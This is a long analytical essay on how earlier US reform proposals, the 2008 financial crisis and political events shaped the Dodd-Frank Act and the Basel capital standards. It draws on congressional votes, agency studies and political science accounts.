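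A 1994 law let the Federal Reserve ban unfair mortgage lending practices, even at firms it did not supervise, but the Fed left this power unused. Around 2000, Gramlich, the Fed governor who warned about such lending, privately urged Greenspan to send examiners into the mortgage companies that banks owned. Greenspan opposed the idea, and Gramlich did not pursue it. The Fed's governors could have adopted new lending rules by majority vote, without approval from Congress or the president. So the proposal stalled inside the agency, without a public vote or much public argument.

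The Fed eventually used its power in July 2008, when it adopted rules that required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay higher-priced mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission pointed out that the market for the riskiest loans had disappeared by then. The Fed approved the rules two months before Lehman failed, so the September panic cannot have been necessary for them, although the wave of foreclosures may well have been.

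Congress had done little before 2007. Warren wrote that a few members had repeatedly introduced bills against abusive mortgage lending and that these "never make it out of committee". In November 2007 one such bill, H.R. 3915, passed the House. Sponsored by the North Carolina Democrat Brad Miller, it would have set up a national licensing system for people who arrange mortgages and required lenders to establish that borrowers had a reasonable ability to repay. It would also have made firms that bundled mortgages into securities liable to borrowers to a limited extent, according to Inman News' *House Passes Controversial Anti-Predatory Lending Bill* (2007).

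The House passed the bill by 291 to 127. It had first rejected a Republican motion to send the bill back to committee, by 188 to 231, as ProPublica's *H.R.3915* records. Sixty-four Republicans voted for the bill, including the senior Republican on the Financial Services Committee, according to CU Times' *Credit Union Trades Continue Educating on Mortgage Reform Impact* (2007). All the votes against came from Republicans.

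Mortgage Daily reported that President Bush and the mortgage bankers opposed the bill. Mortgage brokers were happier with it, because they had successfully lobbied to keep "yield spread premiums", which lenders pay brokers for arranging loans at higher interest rates than the borrowers qualify for. Warren, who thought these payments had helped drive the subprime boom, gave the example of a family that qualified for a 6.5 percent mortgage and ended up with one at 9.5 percent. A bill to stop abusive lending therefore left in place one of the main incentives for such lending, even in the chamber where the bill had a large majority.

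The industry then turned to the Senate, where Inside Mortgage Finance's *House Approves Anti-Predatory Lending Bill; Senate Passage Seen as Less Likely* (2007) gave the bill a lower chance of passing. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 and got no further. The committee's chairman, Christopher Dodd, had been expected to introduce his own bill, possibly without all of the House's restrictions. Congress did quickly enact one part of the House plan, licensing for mortgage originators, in the July 2008 housing law.

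Even H.R. 3915 was a response to trouble in the mortgage market. The American Land Title Association's *House Passes Historic Mortgage Reform Legislation* (2007) refers to "the current mortgage crisis" and quotes a supporter who said the bill was meant to stop it from happening again. Democrats had also taken control of the House in January 2007. Mortgage reform had previously died in committee, and now it won 70 percent of the House vote, but there is no way to tell how much of this change was due to foreclosures and how much to the election.

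### A consumer agency

Warren's essay also proposed a new regulator, the Financial Product Safety Commission. She modeled it on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which sets standards for physical goods. She observed that nobody could buy a toaster with a one-in-five chance of burning down the house, but people could easily refinance with a mortgage that gave them the same chance of losing their home.

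Warren gave two reasons for creating an agency instead of passing more laws. Congress had written consumer credit laws in such detail that they quickly became obsolete. The Truth in Lending Act specified the type size for disclosures but did not deal with loans whose balance grew each month. An agency could update its rules as lenders changed their products. Existing regulators had some power to do this, but their main job was to keep banks sound, and Warren thought this made them care more about whether a product was profitable than about how it affected borrowers.

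This proposal was only a year old when Lehman failed, and no committee had rejected it, so "stalled" is not quite the right word. Bills for a similar body, a Consumer Credit Safety Commission, appeared in the Senate on September 26, 2008, eleven days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and in the House on October 3, according to the Congressional Record's *Consumer Credit Safety Commission*. Congress was about to break for the election and took no action on them. In March 2009 Senators Durbin, Schumer and Kennedy introduced a bill that used Warren's name for the agency, and the Obama administration proposed its own version soon after.

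Specialists were still arguing about the design at that point. In *Considering a Financial Product Safety Commission* (Porter, Draut and colleagues, 2009), the law professor Katherine Porter supported a new agency but thought Warren had picked the wrong model. She argued that a toaster is either safe or unsafe, while a loan, like a drug, can help one person and harm another. She preferred an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, with trials of new credit products and warnings about how to use them.

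In Kingdon's terms, the idea was early in the policy stream when the collapse came. The crisis seems to have shortened a process that often takes many years, and there is little reason to think that Congress would have created such an agency by 2010 without it. It is much less clear whether Congress would have done so later. The proposal addressed complaints about credit cards and payday loans as well as mortgages, and those complaints would have continued without a banking panic.

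### The structure of regulation

Reformers had been trying to simplify the American system of overlapping financial regulators for sixty years. Wall (2015), a paper by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, lists several attempts: the Hoover Commission on government organisation in 1949, the Commission on Money and Credit in 1961, the Hunt Commission in 1971, and a study for the House Banking Committee in 1975. In 1984 a task group of senior officials reviewed these plans and concluded that merging the agencies might "not be enactable by Congress". The Treasury's Blueprint of March 2008 again called for a fundamental restructuring, and Congress did not adopt it either.

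The Blueprint proposed merging the SEC with the CFTC and closing the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings institutions. In the longer run, it would have replaced the whole system with a few regulators, each responsible for one objective, such as market stability or customer protection. Agencies resist mergers that would abolish them, and congressional committees resist mergers that would reduce their authority. The agriculture committees had used their authority over the CFTC effectively in 1998. Some financial firms also benefit from being able to choose their regulator. Customers might have been better off with a simpler system, but hardly any would have based their vote on it.

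Consolidating the financial regulators is the best example of a reform that even the collapse was not enough to achieve. Dodd-Frank closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, but it left the SEC and the CFTC separate and created two new bodies, the Financial Stability Oversight Council and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### Why legislation was so difficult

Wall's general explanation for these failures is that opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one of several veto points. A bill needs a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature, and it usually must get through a committee in each chamber first. In every session of Congress since 1973, about 80 to 90 percent of bills never got a floor vote, and only 2 to 7 percent became law.

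Opponents of reform are also better informed and better funded than the people it would help. Firms adjust to existing rules and come to benefit from them, sometimes because the rules keep out new competitors. They know what they would lose from a change and can pay for lobbyists. Many people would gain from safer banks or clearer mortgages, but most don't know it, and most voters find financial regulation dull. Writing about consumer credit, Warren said that the financial industry had given $133 million to national political campaigns over five years and that consumers had no comparably effective lobby.

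Wall thinks a crisis temporarily removes this disadvantage because it creates visible victims and leaves the industry short of money and sympathy. His examples are Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. But he illustrates his theory with only a few cases and does not test it on a full list of financial laws.

The theory best fits the mortgage bill, H.R. 3915. Organised lenders opposed it, its beneficiaries were borrowers who had not yet taken out a bad loan, and it failed in the Senate. The theory fits the GSE bills less well. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lobbied to protect themselves, but the White House and the House also wanted different reforms, and each could block the other's. A crisis can also help break such a deadlock by making any new regulator look better than none.

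Swaps are the most awkward case. The CFTC already had some power to make rules, so the opponents of regulation were the ones who had to pass a law. They did so twice in just over two years, each time by attaching their provision to a much larger bill. Wall acknowledges that important financial provisions sometimes pass this way. He also argues that two deregulatory laws of the 1990s only look like exceptions, because the old rules had stopped benefiting the firms they once protected. A similar explanation would work for the 2000 Act, since swap dealers gained from it and hardly anyone with influence lost. If so, veto points obstruct a bill much less when organised interests support it.

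### How close was reform without the collapse?

The House votes are the best evidence that some reform was near. The House passed a GSE bill with 79 percent of the vote under Republican control in 2005 and another with 75 percent under Democratic control in 2007. Both shares exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The 2005 vote is particularly useful evidence because house prices were still rising, so no housing bust had prompted it. By 2007 the White House also supported the House bill, which left the Senate as the only obstacle.

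These majorities may overstate support for reform. House members can vote for a popular reform with little risk if they expect the Senate to stop it, and lobbyists may save their effort for the Senate for the same reason. Support in the House also was not growing. The GSE majority was slightly smaller in 2007 than in 2005, though the 2007 bill was tougher.

The Senate record supports a more pessimistic view. None of the three House bills got a vote on the Senate floor in the year it passed the House. S. 190 had no support from the minority party when the Senate Banking Committee approved it in 2005. The Senate voted on GSE reform only after Bear Stearns had nearly failed and while the GSEs were in trouble. But without earlier floor votes, the record doesn't show how many senators supported or opposed the bills. And because few bills pass in any Congress, three years of failure are weak evidence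 about the next ten.

Congress created a stronger GSE regulator in July 2008, before Lehman failed, so the September panic was not necessary for every reform. It is harder to say whether the wider housing bust was necessary. The House had already agreed on most of the new regulator's design, and the White House had come to accept it, so a GSE law would quite possibly have passed within a few years without the bust. That law might have been weaker, since the GSEs would still have had their money and their allies.

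The other cases give less reason to think reform could have passed without a crisis. National licensing for mortgage brokers was fairly uncontroversial and might have passed on its own, but liability for Wall Street firms that bundled mortgages would probably have failed in the Senate. The push for stricter rules on swaps had weakened since 1998, which counts against the idea, from punctuated equilibrium theory, that pressure for reform was building across finance. Pressure was building in housing, where voters could see the harm, but there is no sign of it in derivatives.

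The table sets each proposal beside the law that eventually dealt with the same problem.

| Proposal before the collapse | Where it stopped | Later counterpart in law |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC review of swaps rules (1998) | Congress suspended new rules in 1998 and exempted most swaps in 2000 | Dodd-Frank (2010) requires clearing for many swaps |
| Stronger GSE regulator (H.R. 1461 and S. 190, 2005; H.R. 1427, 2007) | No vote on the Senate floor until July 2008 | Housing and Economic Recovery Act (July 2008) created the Federal Housing Finance Agency |
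| Federal Reserve action on abusive mortgages (from about 2000) | The Fed's own leadership | Fed rules on higher-priced mortgages (July 2008) |
| Mortgage licensing and an ability-to-repay test (H.R. 3915, 2007) | Senate Banking Committee | Licensing in the July 2008 housing law; a general ability-to-repay rule in Dodd-Frank |
| Financial Product Safety Commission (2007) | No bill in Congress until after Lehman's failure | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under Dodd-Frank |
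| Merger of financial regulators (1949 to March 2008) | Congress did not adopt the plans | Dodd-Frank closed the Office of Thrift Supervision; the SEC and CFTC remain separate |

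## How did the crisis become the Dodd-Frank Act?

The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy. The panic had largely subsided before the end of 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Congress wrote the law in much calmer conditions than those that prompted it. By then the collapse affected legislation mainly through the election that followed and public anger at the bank rescues.

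### From Lehman to the white paper

Officials were already reviewing financial regulation when Lehman failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Regulatory Reform and the 111th Congress* says the failure of AIG "accelerated" that review and turned some of the debate towards the areas in most distress. Many proposals were ready too. Woolley and Ziegler (2011) note in *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* that American experts had largely agreed on several reforms before the crisis.

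Obama put economic stimulus and health care ahead of financial reform when he took office in January 2009. On June 17 his Treasury published a white paper that became the template for the bills in both chambers. It proposed a council of regulators to watch for dangers to the whole system, a consumer protection agency, registration for hedge funds and central clearing for swaps. Paulson's Blueprint had assigned the job of watching the whole system to the Federal Reserve. The white paper gave that job to the council but left the Fed in charge of supervising the largest firms.

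Woolley and Ziegler call this approach "preservationist". The new administration continued its predecessor's emergency measures and kept most agencies and large firms in place. A severe crisis may make a government more cautious, because officials who are still trying to steady the banks do not want to dismantle them.

The panic most clearly changed officials' minds about swaps. The Treasury had helped exempt them from regulation in 2000, when most experts thought swaps moved risk to those best able to bear it. In the white paper, the Treasury acknowledged that swaps and other derivatives had instead spread trouble through the financial sector. The New York Fed had been meeting dealers since 2005 to improve the market's infrastructure, but that work did not amount to a proposal to reverse the 2000 law. The Treasury's reversal is hard to explain without Bear Stearns, Lehman and AIG.

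### How much did the crisis add to the majority?

Democrats passed the Act with hardly any Republican votes, so whether it required the crisis depends largely on why there were so many Democrats in Congress. The crisis was a significant issue in the November 2008 election, seven weeks after Lehman failed, but the party had already been gaining seats. The election is therefore a confounder, because it helped produce the Act and the crisis was only one of the things that decided the election.

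Democrats had won the House in 2006 with 233 of 435 seats. In the spring of 2008 they took three more from the Republicans in special elections in Illinois, Louisiana and Mississippi, and in November they reached 257. Their Senate caucus, including two independents, grew from 51 members to 59, and reached 60 in 2009 after the Pennsylvania Republican Arlen Specter changed parties. President Bush was unpopular and the economy had been in recession since December 2007, so the Democrats would very probably have kept Congress without the September panic. The presidency is less certain, since Obama and John McCain were close in national polls in early September.

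The Democrats gained 21 House seats in November 2008, and the House first passed the bill by 223 to 202, so eleven changed votes would have defeated it. This suggests that the Act needed about eleven of those seats. The comparison is rough, because several of the new members voted against the bill and party leaders would presumably have offered more concessions if they had had fewer votes to spare.

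On July 15, 2010, supporters in the Senate needed 60 votes to waive budget rules, and they got exactly 60, including three Republicans. A Democratic caucus of 51 would have needed at least nine Republican votes. Even a small effect of the panic on the Senate elections could therefore have been decisive. Al Franken won his Minnesota seat by 312 votes, and the panic could easily have changed that many votes. Other Democratic gains had nothing to do with banks. In Alaska, Mark Begich narrowly beat the Republican Ted Stevens eight days after a jury convicted Stevens of failing to report gifts, a verdict that a judge later threw out.

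A Democratic majority would probably have passed some financial law even without a panic. The House had approved H.R. 3915, the mortgage bill, under the smaller majority of 2007. In May 2009, a month before the white paper, it passed a successor, H.R. 1728, which became Title XIV of Dodd-Frank. LLSDC's *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Financial Protection Act*, a legislative history compiled by law librarians in Washington, documents this sequence. There is no similar record of Democrats trying before Lehman to force swaps through clearinghouses or to create a procedure for winding up giant firms. The election may explain why a financial bill had enough votes but not why it covered swaps and the winding up of giant firms.

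### The House bill

House committees took up reform one issue at a time. Barney Frank, who chaired the Financial Services Committee, then merged parts of nine bills into H.R. 4173.

Frank's main difficulty was with his own party. The New Democrat Coalition, a group of 68 moderates, had close ties to the banks. It persuaded his committee to exempt "end users", companies that use swaps to offset ordinary business risks, from the draft swaps rules. Melissa Bean of Illinois, one of the coalition's leaders, endangered the whole bill over a clause that let states apply stricter consumer laws to banks (Kus 2016, *Dodd-Frank*). According to Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of consumer groups and labour unions, House leaders settled with the moderates late on December 8, which allowed the debate to begin.

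By the time the House voted on December 11, Republicans were arguing that the emergency was over. Representative Charles Dent of Pennsylvania moved to delete the whole bill and replace it with an early end to the $700 billion rescue programme. Frank replied that the emergency was not over on "Main Street". The House had already rejected the Republicans' own plan for regulation by 175 to 251, according to the Congressional Record (2009). Dent's motion also lost, by 190 to 232, with 19 Democrats in favour, and the House then passed the bill. No Republican voted for the bill and 27 Democrats voted against it, so the result was not quite the "strict party-line vote" that Woolley and Ziegler describe.

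The crisis had also given opponents of reform a popular cause in opposing bailouts. Most House Republicans had voted against the bank rescue in 2008, even though a president of their own party asked for it. A year later they could present new regulation as a continuation of the rescue and accuse Democrats of making bailouts permanent.

### Bonuses, a lost seat and a lawsuit

The Volcker rule, which limits banks' trading for their own profit, is probably the best-known restriction on banks in the Act, but it was not in the bill that the House passed. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman who was advising Obama, had proposed such limits in January 2009 in a report by the Group of Thirty, a private advisory body. The white paper gave the idea little space, Obama left it out of a major speech that September, and the House bill allowed the Fed to restrict such trading but did not require it to.

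In October 2009 Goldman Sachs and other investment banks announced plans for large bonuses. White House polling over the following weeks showed that the public thought Obama was too close to Wall Street. In late December Obama decided to back Volcker, over the objections of Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner and the economic adviser Larry Summers, and he announced the decision in January 2010. The collapse was a more distant cause, since people would have resented the bonuses much less if taxpayers had not just rescued the industry. But the timing depended on the banks' pay decisions and the president's polling.

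On January 19, days before the announcement, the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts for the seat of the late Edward Kennedy. His win left the Democratic caucus with 59 senators, one short of the number needed to end debate. Many in Congress saw the Volcker proposal as a response to this defeat. Volcker told the Senate Banking Committee that Obama had made his decision earlier, and its chairman, Christopher Dodd, accepted this. But Dodd complained that the idea had come late, after 52 hearings, and said he did not want to end up "begging for a 60th vote".

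The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission held televised hearings the same month. Several bank executives appeared unrepentant, which Woolley and Ziegler think helped the case for tougher measures. But the commission did not report until six months after Obama signed the Act, so Congress passed it without the commission's findings.

Dodd's committee sent its bill to the full Senate on April 15. The next day the SEC sued Goldman Sachs for fraud, alleging that Goldman had sold investors a product tied to subprime mortgages without telling them that a hedge fund betting against the mortgages had helped choose them. Woolley and Ziegler consider the suit a major boost to reform. In May, Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin proposed a stronger Volcker rule, which put the ban into the law instead of leaving it to regulators.

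The bill had already left committee when the suit was filed, so the suit could only have affected the bill's strictness or its chances on the floor. The suit also didn't depend on the September panic. Rating agencies had downgraded almost all the mortgage securities behind the Goldman product by January 2008, eight months before Lehman failed. A housing bust without a panic could have led to much the same suit.

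The swaps rules became stricter partly because of a primary election in Arkansas. Senator Blanche Lincoln chaired the Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. She had angered her party's left over health care and labour law, and the state's union federation backed a challenger. Lincoln then pushed for tougher rules than the House or the Senate Banking Committee had drafted. Her amendment required banks to move their swaps business into separate companies with their own capital. In the final negotiations she let banks keep interest rate and currency swaps, which make up most of the market. Woolley and Ziegler doubt that such strict language would have made it into the Act without the primary challenge.

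The Senate passed its version on May 20 by 59 to 39, and negotiators from the two chambers met from June 10 to June 29. They needed Brown's vote, so they weakened the Volcker rule to let banks put up to 3 percent of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds.

The House approved the final text on June 30 by 237 to 192. Three Republicans voted for it and 19 Democrats against, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 413*. On July 15, the Senate waived the budget rules by 60 to 39, exactly the three-fifths required, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00207*. It then adopted the bill by the same count. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 208* lists 55 Democrats, two independents and three Republicans in favor. The Democrats had lost one vote when Robert Byrd died in June, and they lost another because Russ Feingold of Wisconsin thought the bill too weak and voted against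 it.

### How the consumer bureau survived

Woolley and Ziegler call Elizabeth Warren's idea for a consumer agency a well-developed proposal that the crisis made politically possible. The crisis did help the idea in a traceable way, though "well-developed" is generous given how unsettled the design still was.

When Congress approved the bank rescue in October 2008, it also created a panel to oversee how the Treasury spent the money. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, appointed Warren to it, and she became its chair. She soon appeared often on television to criticize the rescue. In January 2009 the panel published a report on regulatory reform that recommended a new regulator for consumer credit. Warren already had influence because she had known Obama since 2004 and had become well known in a fight over bankruptcy law in 2005. But without the panic there would have been no rescue, and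 so no panel for her to lead.

The administration was slow to support a consumer protection agency. Geithner did not mention consumers when he presented his plans to Congress in March 2009, and the White House was still undecided in late May. A group of senators wrote to Geithner to ask for the agency, and the administration's white paper included it. Dodd later recalled that when he told other legislators that consumer protection should be the basis of the bill, they looked at him as if he were crazy.

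The industry had not taken the idea very seriously until then. A lobbyist for the Financial Services Roundtable, which represented large firms, now said, "our goal is to kill it". Bankers told Congress that traditional banks had not caused the crisis, and that a new agency would raise costs and reduce customers' choices. Many bad mortgages did come from lenders outside the banking system, as the bankers' argument suggested, but no federal agency was regularly examining those lenders, which was an argument for the bureau.

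Opponents weakened the agency several times. They removed a requirement that lenders offer simple, standard products, which would have made prices easier for customers to compare. The Los Angeles Times' *House panel backs creation of Consumer Financial Protection Agency* (2009) reported that the House Financial Services Committee approved the agency in October 2009 by 39 to 29, with significant changes. Car dealers won their exemption with help from the Senate, which voted 60 to 30 to tell its negotiators to accept it.

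The agency came closest to defeat on the House floor, where Walt Minnick, an Idaho Democrat, proposed replacing it with a council of twelve existing regulators. His amendment failed 208 to 223, according to CU Times' *House Defeats Amendment to Kill CFPA* (2009). If eight members had switched their votes, the agency would have been removed from the House bill.

Kus, a sociologist, thinks the agency survived mainly because the banks were divided. In July 2009 the small banks' association opposed it as firmly as the large banks did. Frank then publicly warned small banks not to let their "big, big brothers" hide behind them. Legislators later agreed to let the existing regulators keep enforcement at banks with $10 billion or less in assets. Kus writes at one point that small banks then supported the bill, but in her conclusion she claims only that they withdrew their challenge. The second claim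 is easier to believe, because Woolley and Ziegler list the same association among the agency's opponents.

This fits the idea that a crisis helps reform by discrediting its opponents. Hardly anyone blamed small banks or car dealers for the collapse, and both won exemptions. The largest banks, which people did blame, failed to stop the bureau. Frank said the big banks had lost most of their political influence in the crash, while community banks and credit unions still had theirs.

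The Senate bill put the bureau inside the Federal Reserve but gave the Fed no control over it. The bureau has a single director, and other regulators can block one of its rules only if two-thirds of FSOC votes that the rule would endanger the banking system. Woolley and Ziegler find this much independence remarkable, given how hard the industry had fought. The bureau's opponents did keep Warren from becoming its first director.

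### Two-tiered politics

Wall describes the industry's temporary loss of money and sympathy. Woolley and Ziegler think it also faced organised opposition, which was new. They describe a "two-tiered" politics in which both parties tried to stay on good terms with the financial elite while responding to grass-roots groups that were angry with it. Democrats were responding to unions, consumer advocates and online activists, and Republicans to groups including the Tea Party, a populist movement that opposed the bailouts.

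Specialists and established firms shaped the rules on systemic risk, where few trade associations saw any point in opposing a new council. Grass-roots groups had more effect on the consumer bureau, the Volcker rule and swaps. Americans for Financial Reform, launched in June 2009, brought together more than 250 organisations. Its annual budget was about $1.5 million, a tiny fraction of what the large business lobbies spent, but Woolley and Ziegler consider it the first united voice from outside the industry in American financial politics. It hired or borrowed enough expertise to argue about clearinghouses as well as credit cards, and it backed Lincoln's amendment when the industry expected negotiators to drop it.

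Their lobbying figures are weaker evidence. They report that 788 organisations registered to lobby on the bill and that only 36 percent were mainstream financial groups. This shows that the bill affected many interests, but not that the remaining groups wanted stricter rules. Boeing, IBM and Caterpillar opposed the swaps proposals, while a coalition that included heating-oil firms and truckers wanted tight rules because it blamed speculators for distorting commodity prices.

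It is also difficult to isolate what the advocates achieved, because the Goldman suit, the polls and the White House were all pushing in the same direction within a few months. Woolley and Ziegler say only that it is unclear whether the bureau or the Volcker rule would have survived without Americans for Financial Reform. A follow-up paper, *After Dodd-Frank*, makes the stronger claim that, after the Act passed, small advocacy groups helped prevent the industry from dominating the writing of detailed rules.

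Woolley and Ziegler report that Google searches and news coverage for financial reform stayed consistently below those for health care, and that *Time* left Dodd-Frank out of a graphic of the major events of 2010. If the crisis had led to reform mainly by drawing public attention to regulation, one would expect more interest than this. But the crisis did change the argument among those who were paying attention. Woolley and Ziegler write that after 2008, neither the firms nor their allies in either party could plausibly claim that market discipline was enough.

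### Old proposals, new ones and failures

The Act combined proposals of very different ages.

| Provision | Origin | Result in 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance from out-of-state insurers | House bills of 2006 and 2007 | Enacted |
| Mortgage lending standards | House bill of 2007 | Enacted |
| Clearing for swaps | CFTC questions of 1998 | Enacted, with an exemption for many end users |
| Watch on systemic risk | Paulson's Blueprint, March 2008 | Enacted, with a council in place of the Fed |
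| Consumer bureau | Warren's essay of 2007 | Enacted, with exemptions |
| Volcker rule | Group of Thirty report, January 2009 | Enacted in weakened form |
| Separate companies for swaps dealing | Lincoln's amendment, 2010 | Enacted in part |
| Cap on bank size | Brown-Kaufman amendment, 2010 | Rejected |
| Merger of regulators | Plans going back to 1949 | One agency closed |

The insurance provision had the least to do with the crisis. It settled which state may tax and regulate a policy when the insurer has no licence in the customer's home state. The House had passed versions of it under Republican control in 2006 and under Democratic control in 2007, so the crisis contributed little to its passage beyond a large bill that could include it.

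LLSDC also lists a derivatives bill, H.R. 6604, among the forerunners of the swaps title. The bill dates from July 2008, when oil prices were near a record, and the House passed it the week Lehman failed. So some pressure for tighter derivatives rules had returned before the panic, but it came from anger about energy prices and speculation, not from fear that a firm like AIG might fail.

The new proposals are harder to reconcile with the view that reformers must act before attention fades. The president endorsed the Volcker rule sixteen months after Lehman collapsed, and Lincoln's amendment came even later. Anger about bonuses and bailouts kept the policy window open and made the bill stricter in some respects as the panic receded.

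That anger was not enough to shrink the largest banks. Senators Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware proposed an amendment to limit how much any bank could borrow relative to the size of the US economy and cap its share of the country's insured deposits. Their supporters argued that governments will always rescue a bank whose failure would be catastrophic, so the only reliable solution is to make banks smaller. An opponent could answer that Lehman's failure was catastrophic even though it was far from the largest firm. The Senate rejected the amendment on May 6, 2010, by 33 to 61. The Senate had only 41 Republicans, so at least 20 of the votes against it must have come from the Democratic caucus.

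Congress also did little about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which taxpayers were supporting. The July 2008 housing law had given them a new regulator, but nobody had decided what should become of them. Republicans repeatedly pointed out this omission in the House debate, and their alternative bill would have phased out the public subsidy.

Plans to consolidate the regulators got further than the cap on bank size. Dodd's first draft, in November 2009, would have stripped the Fed of all its supervisory powers as part of a thorough redesign. By March 2010 the Senate had moved towards the House plan, which grouped the existing agencies in a council. Banks preferred to keep the regulators they knew, and many specialists thought that nobody else had the Fed's expertise. The collapse had made it politically risky to side with large banks, but the agriculture committees had no comparable reason to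 give up oversight of the CFTC.

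## Would Basel III have been agreed without the crisis?

The central banks and supervisors on the Basel Committee can agree on a standard such as Basel III without a legislature's approval, whereas the Dodd-Frank Act needed 60 votes in the Senate. If a crisis helps reform mainly by getting bills past opposition in the legislature, an agreement among supervisors should depend much less on a crisis.

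### How the Committee makes a standard

Under its charter, the Basel Committee decides by consensus, and its members send officials senior enough to commit their institutions, such as a deputy governor or a head of banking supervision. It seeks comments from banks and non-member countries, and asks the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee it to endorse its major decisions.

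The standards do not bind banks directly, so national authorities then write their own rules. In the United States, the banking regulators issued the main Basel III rules themselves in July 2013 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Implementation of the Basel Capital Regulatory Framework*). Legislators have more say in the European Union, which adopted Basel II through a directive that the Council and the European Parliament signed in June 2006 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes adoption of Capital Requirements Directive*, 2006).

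Countries can also adopt less than they agreed to. Institutional Investor's *Basel Under Threat* describes the dismay of European bankers and regulators when American officials said only ten large US banks would have to follow Basel II. US regulators have proposed but not finalized rules for the last parts of Basel III, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Because the Basel Committee works by consensus, any member can hold up an agreement. But the members meet several times a year, mostly out of public view. Charles Goodhart, who wrote a history of the Committee, says its early members deliberately cultivated a "'club'-like atmosphere" that made compromise easier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A committee like this can revise technical rules without waiting for the public to take an interest, but it can loosen them this way as well as tighten them.

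### Basel I and Basel II

Central bank governors set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974 because the collapse of the German bank Herstatt had disturbed international markets.

Basel I also followed a crisis. When Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in the early 1980s, supervisors worried that the capital of the main international banks was shrinking as the risks grew. They also wanted to stop banks from gaining an advantage through lenient rules at home. The G10 central bank governors approved the accord in July 1988. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

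In 1996 the Basel Committee added a capital requirement for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in the prices of traded assets such as bonds, shares and currencies. The Committee's account of its history does not link this change to any crisis. Supervisors seem to have tightened an international standard in fairly calm conditions, although the same amendment let banks calculate the new requirement with their own models.

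The Committee proposed Basel II in June 1999 and published it in June 2004. The Asian financial crisis and the rescue of LTCM were recent when the work began, but nothing comparable to the Latin American debt crisis was threatening the main international banks. Supervisors mostly thought the old accord was out of date. The Federal Reserve's vice chairman told senators that American supervisors believed Basel I had to be replaced for the largest banks (Ferguson 2003, *Basel II*). Basel I's risk weights were crude, so a bank could often cut its capital requirement without cutting its risk. Basel II let large banks use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default and how much the bank would lose if they did.

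Regulators tested the new formulas before adopting them. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) covers 26 American institutions. Their total minimum capital requirements would have fallen by 15.5 percent, and the median institution's by 26 percent. Some of the largest reductions were for housing loans. Before adjusting for reserves, required capital would have fallen 61 percent for ordinary home mortgages and 74 percent for home equity loans, and risen 66 percent for credit cards.

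The American agencies cautioned that banks had supplied rough data during good economic times, which lowered the results. They could not say whether the study overstated or understated the capital that a finished Basel II would require. But the size of the drop concerned them enough that they investigated it.

A wider study the next year, the Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006), estimated a smaller reduction in required capital, averaging 6.8 percent at large, internationally active banks in the main member countries. The Committee could have offset this simply by raising the multiplier of 1.06 that Basel II applied to risk-weighted assets for credit under the model-based approaches. In May 2006 the Basel Committee (2006) kept the multiplier at 1.06, citing uncertainty in the data, and said it expected supervisors to make sure that banks kept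 a solid capital base.

The Committee decided to wait and see, even though its own study predicted a fall in required capital and no legislature was preventing it from acting. This decision is some of the best evidence about what it would have done without a crisis.

### The American dispute over the leverage ratio

Under US rules, a bank counted as undercapitalised if its core capital was below 4 percent of its total assets. This minimum leverage ratio would limit how far capital could fall under Basel II, so American regulators and banks argued over whether to keep it.

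Donald Powell, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), defended the leverage ratio before the Senate Banking Committee. Powell (2005), in *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, estimated that if the 26 institutions in the American study held only the capital that Basel II's formulas required, 17 would fall below the ratio's 4 percent threshold, compared with three under the existing risk-based rules.

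Powell argued that no model could reliably predict a bank's worst losses, and that Basel II left out some risks entirely, including liquidity risk. Basel II also depended on banks' own judgement. In the study, different banks gave the same mortgages risk weights from 5 percent to 80 percent. With an 8 percent capital requirement, $100 of mortgages would need 40 cents of capital at the lowest weight and $6.40 at the highest. A 4 percent leverage ratio would require $4 in both cases.

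That insensitivity to risk is also the main objection to a leverage ratio. A bank must hold as much capital against a government bond as against a speculative loan, which may encourage it to choose the loan. Large American banks also complained that many of their foreign competitors faced no such rule, according to *Risk-Based Capital*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The banks had some sympathy at the Federal Reserve. Slides by the finance professor Richard Herring (2007) record Greenspan as saying the ratio could be phased out, and quote the Fed governor Susan Bies as saying in 2005 that it "has got to disappear".

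The FDIC won the argument in the United States. The 2006 proposal for adopting Basel II there kept the leverage ratio and, for at least three years, limited how far a bank's risk-based capital could fall, according to the FDIC (2006). Regulators preserved a safeguard in good times, over the objections of large banks. But they were keeping an existing rule, which is easier than persuading other countries to adopt it.

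In October 2006, Sheila Bair, the FDIC's chairman, told a conference of the world's bank supervisors in Mexico that the time was right to discuss an international leverage ratio (Bair 2006). She also wanted the Basel Committee to review its definition of capital, as it had said it would in the 2004 accord. In Chicago the next day, she said that several large European banks would count as undercapitalised under the American ratio (Bair 2006). This strengthened her argument for an international rule but made consensus harder to reach, since European supervisors would have had to agree to a standard that some of their own large banks failed.

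### What else was on the shelf

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) were developing the case for macroprudential regulation before the crisis. In the speech *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, BIS general manager Crockett (2000) pointed out that one bank can sensibly lend less in a recession, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and the quality of their existing loans falls.

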